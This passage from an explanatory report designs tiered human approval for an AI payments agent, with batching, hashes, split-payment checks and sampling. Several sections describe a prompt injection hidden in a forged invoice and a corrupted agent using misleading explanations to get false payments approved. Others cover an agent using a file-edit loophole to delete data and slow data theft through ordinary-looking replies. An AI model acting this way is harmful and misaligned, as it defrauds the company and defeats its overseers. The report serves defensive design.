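| Correcting a ledger entry | Runs alone, or with a notification | One approver | Runs alone unless it is unusual or the user has set a boundary |
| Paying a regular supplier | Approval if risky or irreversible | Stricter approval, by one or more people | Approval if high-stakes or irreversible |
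| Paying a new account | Approval | Stricter approval, by one or more people | Approval |

AWS's two pages agree about the extremes but differ on reversible changes, which make up much of the work. If the agent makes 720 such changes a day and each takes two minutes to review, the security page's baseline would require 24 hours of reviewing, while the reliability page's guidance would require none. AWS describes the baseline as a starting point, so a company can depart from it but must do so deliberately.

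None of these schemes specifies how many people must approve a payment. AWS's security page leaves that to the company's risk policy, and Singapore's triggers only determine when a human must decide, so a company under a two-person rule has to add that requirement itself. The Singapore Consensus also suggests relaxing approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A company can't relax a legal requirement that way, and a clean record may only mean nobody noticed the agent's faults.

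Hidden instructions could cause an AI model to label a payment low-risk, so AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final tier, with a model's assessment as an optional input. It also recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway that handles the agent's requests, so that a prohibited action is blocked before it runs.

AWS's advice on what to show approvers is less convincing. It recommends including the agent's reasoning in each request, which could help a reviewer understand an unusual payment. But a corrupted agent could use that explanation to make a false payment look legitimate. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind paper that describes possible attacks designed to tire approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Approvers should see the invoice and supplier record first, and the agent's explanation only after they have compared the two.

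### Conditions for a batch that people can review

Batch approval of payments should avoid the problems in Cigna's system. Six conditions would help, but the support for them varies, and none of it comes from tests on batches of payments.

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The batch contains similar payments | Design judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions but did not test it. |
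| The batch has a size limit | Indirect evidence. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The exact limit is a judgement. |
| The screen shows totals and outliers | Evidence from one incident. A Citigroup employee caught the $81 trillion credit after noticing a problem with account balances. |
| Approvers can reject any single payment | Indirect evidence. Doctors in Boston heeded fewer drug alerts after new software let them dismiss a batch with one click, though other features changed too. |
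| Any change to the contents cancels the approval | Design judgement, with a precedent in code review. |
| Software looks for payments split to stay under a limit | Design judgement, with a precedent in banks' checks for money laundering. |

Payments count as similar if the same facts determine whether they are correct. For example, twelve payments to regular suppliers whose account numbers have not changed for a year make a good batch. Batching payments that share only the software's "low risk" label would repeat Cigna's mistake.

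The software could mark a payment as an outlier if it is larger than any other to that supplier in the past year. But people may then look less closely at the unmarked payments, just as radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. A thief who knows the rule will also keep the amount low enough to go unmarked. Approvers should therefore check the account number on every payment, marked or not.

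The payment system can make approvals lapse after a change by using a hash, a short code calculated from a set of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different hash. The system stores the hash with the approval, calculates it again just before sending the money, and stops the batch if the two differ. The data must include the account number. If the data included only "supplier 318", an agent could change that supplier's bank details after the approval without changing the hash. When an approver rejects one payment, the system can remove it and let the rest proceed. But if anything else alters a payment, the whole batch should go back for review, because the totals that the approvers relied on are no longer correct.

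To catch split payments, the software must check payments across batches. Suppose payments above $10,000 need individual approval, and the agent drafts payments of $4,000 to the same account on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each would pass as routine. If the software adds up payments to the same account over seven days, Wednesday's payment brings the total to $12,000 and needs individual approval. The company may already have lost $8,000 by then, so a waiting period for new accounts would help. A seven-day window also misses slower splitting, while a longer one would flag honest suppliers who invoice often. If a thief spreads the money over several accounts, only a cap on total payments to all new accounts, like the $20,000 a day suggested earlier, will limit the loss.

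A company may also want to approve routine payments in advance. AWS allows such standing approvals if they are narrow, auditable and revocable. Riskier operations must be either excluded or periodically reconfirmed. An approval for the monthly office rent could name the landlord, account number, exact amount and last month covered. "Approve all rent payments" would be too broad because it would let the agent choose the account.

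### A design for 4,000 actions a day

The design below applies these tiers and batches to the payments agent. All its figures are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Tier | Actions a day | Human review | Reviewer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible payments | 8 | Two people check each one, 5 minutes per person | 80 |
| Routine payments | 72 | Two people check six batches of 12, 6 minutes per person per batch | 72 |
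| Reversible changes | 720 | Software checks all and sends 36 to one person, 2 minutes each | 72 |
| Everything else | 3,200 | The system logs all, and one person samples 60, 1 minute each | 60 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 284 |

The top tier contains payments that the company probably could not recover, such as large ones and first payments to a new account. It also includes changes to a supplier's bank details, because they redirect every later payment. Payments to regular suppliers are easier to correct, since the company can usually deduct an overpayment from the next invoice. Reversible changes include corrections to the ledger and edits to a supplier's phone number. The last tier is almost entirely reading and searching.

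The total is about 4.7 hours a day, compared with 100 hours if two people approved every action at 45 seconds each. The two approvers each spend 76 minutes, and a third employee spends 132 minutes on the other two tiers. That employee handles 96 items, enough for fatigue to become a problem, so the company should spread them over the day or between two people.

Most of the time saved comes from not having people approve the other 3,920 actions, and little comes from batching. Six minutes for a batch of 12 payments allows 30 seconds per payment, compared with the 45 seconds assumed earlier for a proper check. If the two people approved all 72 payments singly at 45 seconds each, they would need 108 minutes a day between them instead of 72. A company that doubts its approvers' attention could therefore drop batching and add 36 minutes a day to their combined approval time.

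The 30 seconds are enough only if the approvers have little to look up. The screen can show the account number on the invoice next to the one in a supplier record that the agent cannot edit. The two approvers should decide without seeing each other's answers. With six batches in an eight-hour day, a routine payment waits up to 80 minutes for its batch to fill, which should rarely matter. AWS recommends a time limit on each request. When it expires, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, which for a payment is not to send the money.

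As the table shows, the software passes 684 of the 720 reversible changes, and nobody reviews them. If the software consistently missed some kind of problem, the company might not find out. Taking 20 of the 60 daily samples from those 684 changes would help without increasing the total, though some of those 20 may take longer than a minute to check.

The sample of 60 measures error rates well but rarely catches a particular mistake. If 1% of the 3,200 logged actions are wrong, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is

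1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Over five working days it rises to about 95%, but any one harmful action has less than a 2% chance of being in the sample. The company also has to plant false payments in the batches, since the nurses' and testers' results give no reason to assume two approvers will notice false payments. The MASAI trial does not support leaving the lower tiers mostly unread, because at least one reader examined every scan in it.

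### When an action lands in the wrong tier

Suppose the software puts a payment to a thief's account in the wrong tier. If the payment goes into a routine batch, two people still see it, but for 30 seconds each instead of five minutes. If the software treats it as a reversible change, a person sees it only if the software's own check flags it, which happens to one change in 20. If it goes into the lowest tier, almost certainly no one will notice it until the money has left.

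Such mistakes are likely when the tier depends on an action's name rather than its effect. "Update supplier record" sounds reversible, but the record includes the bank account number as well as the phone number, so the rules have to distinguish between the two fields. The agent in Ji and colleagues' tests used a similar loophole when it deleted stored items by editing a file.

As a backstop, the credentials the agent uses for the lower tiers should not be able to release money or change bank details. A payment wrongly sorted into a lower tier then fails instead of going through without anyone seeing it. Anything the rules do not cover should go to the top tier.

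More caution would take more of the reviewers' time, however. If the software moved 24 of the 72 routine payments to the top tier, the reviewers' total would rise from 284 minutes to 500. Under that pressure, the approvers might start to hurry, or a manager might loosen the rules. The company should count how many payments the rules send to each tier every day and investigate any changes.

### Harmless steps that add up

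Sorting actions one at a time misses harm that comes from combining them. An agent following instructions hidden in a forged invoice might change a supplier's contact email, mark the invoice as matched to a real purchase order, and then draft a payment of ordinary size. The first two steps are reversible, and the payment looks routine. If an approver emails the supplier to confirm the payment, the thief will receive the email and reply.

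The approvers need the recent history of each payment as well as its current details. The screen could show every change to the supplier's record in the past 30 days, and the software could move the payment to the top tier if anyone has changed the contact details in that time. If the account number is new, the approvers should ring a telephone number from an earlier contract, because the agent can edit the one in the supplier's record. Showing a person the agent's plan for the whole task may also help, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but few single commands.

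Bengio and colleagues describe another safeguard from Google Cloud, an "undo stack" that groups an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. With an undo stack, approvers who reject the payment could also undo the email change and the false match. Otherwise, the altered record would remain in place for the next attempt.

These safeguards work because the harm ends in a payment, which people review. Data theft may not end in a step that people review. An agent that reads supplier records all day as part of its job could leak a few account numbers at a time across many ordinary-looking replies to suppliers' queries. Each message might pass every check. Limiting how many records the agent can read and whom it can write to would reduce the damage, but the design is still weakest against data theft, and more payment approvals would not help.

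### Batches under a rule written for each transaction

A rule's wording determines whether two people can satisfy it by approving a batch. Under NIST's control on dual authorisation, an organisation could define "release a payment batch" as the command, and two approvals of the batch would then meet the requirement. Batch approval is harder to justify under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, because a reviewer who confirms 12 face matches with one click would have trouble showing that they verified each one separately.

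Many companies have an internal policy that two people must approve every payment. The two approvers can satisfy it on a screen with 12 payments if each records a decision on every payment. The log then contains 24 decisions, and the batch only arranges the work. With an "approve all" button, the log contains two decisions for 12 payments, and the company has to argue that each decision covered everything on the screen. Drozd's ruling on Cigna shows that such an argument can fail when the person signing has not examined the individual cases, although the ruling interprets health plans and doesn't govern payments.

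Separate decisions would also help an external auditor, who could trace each payment to the two people who approved it and the documents they opened. But ticking 12 boxes can become as automatic as clicking one button. If the approvers miss false payments that the company plants in the batches, it should make the batches smaller or return to approving payments one at a time.
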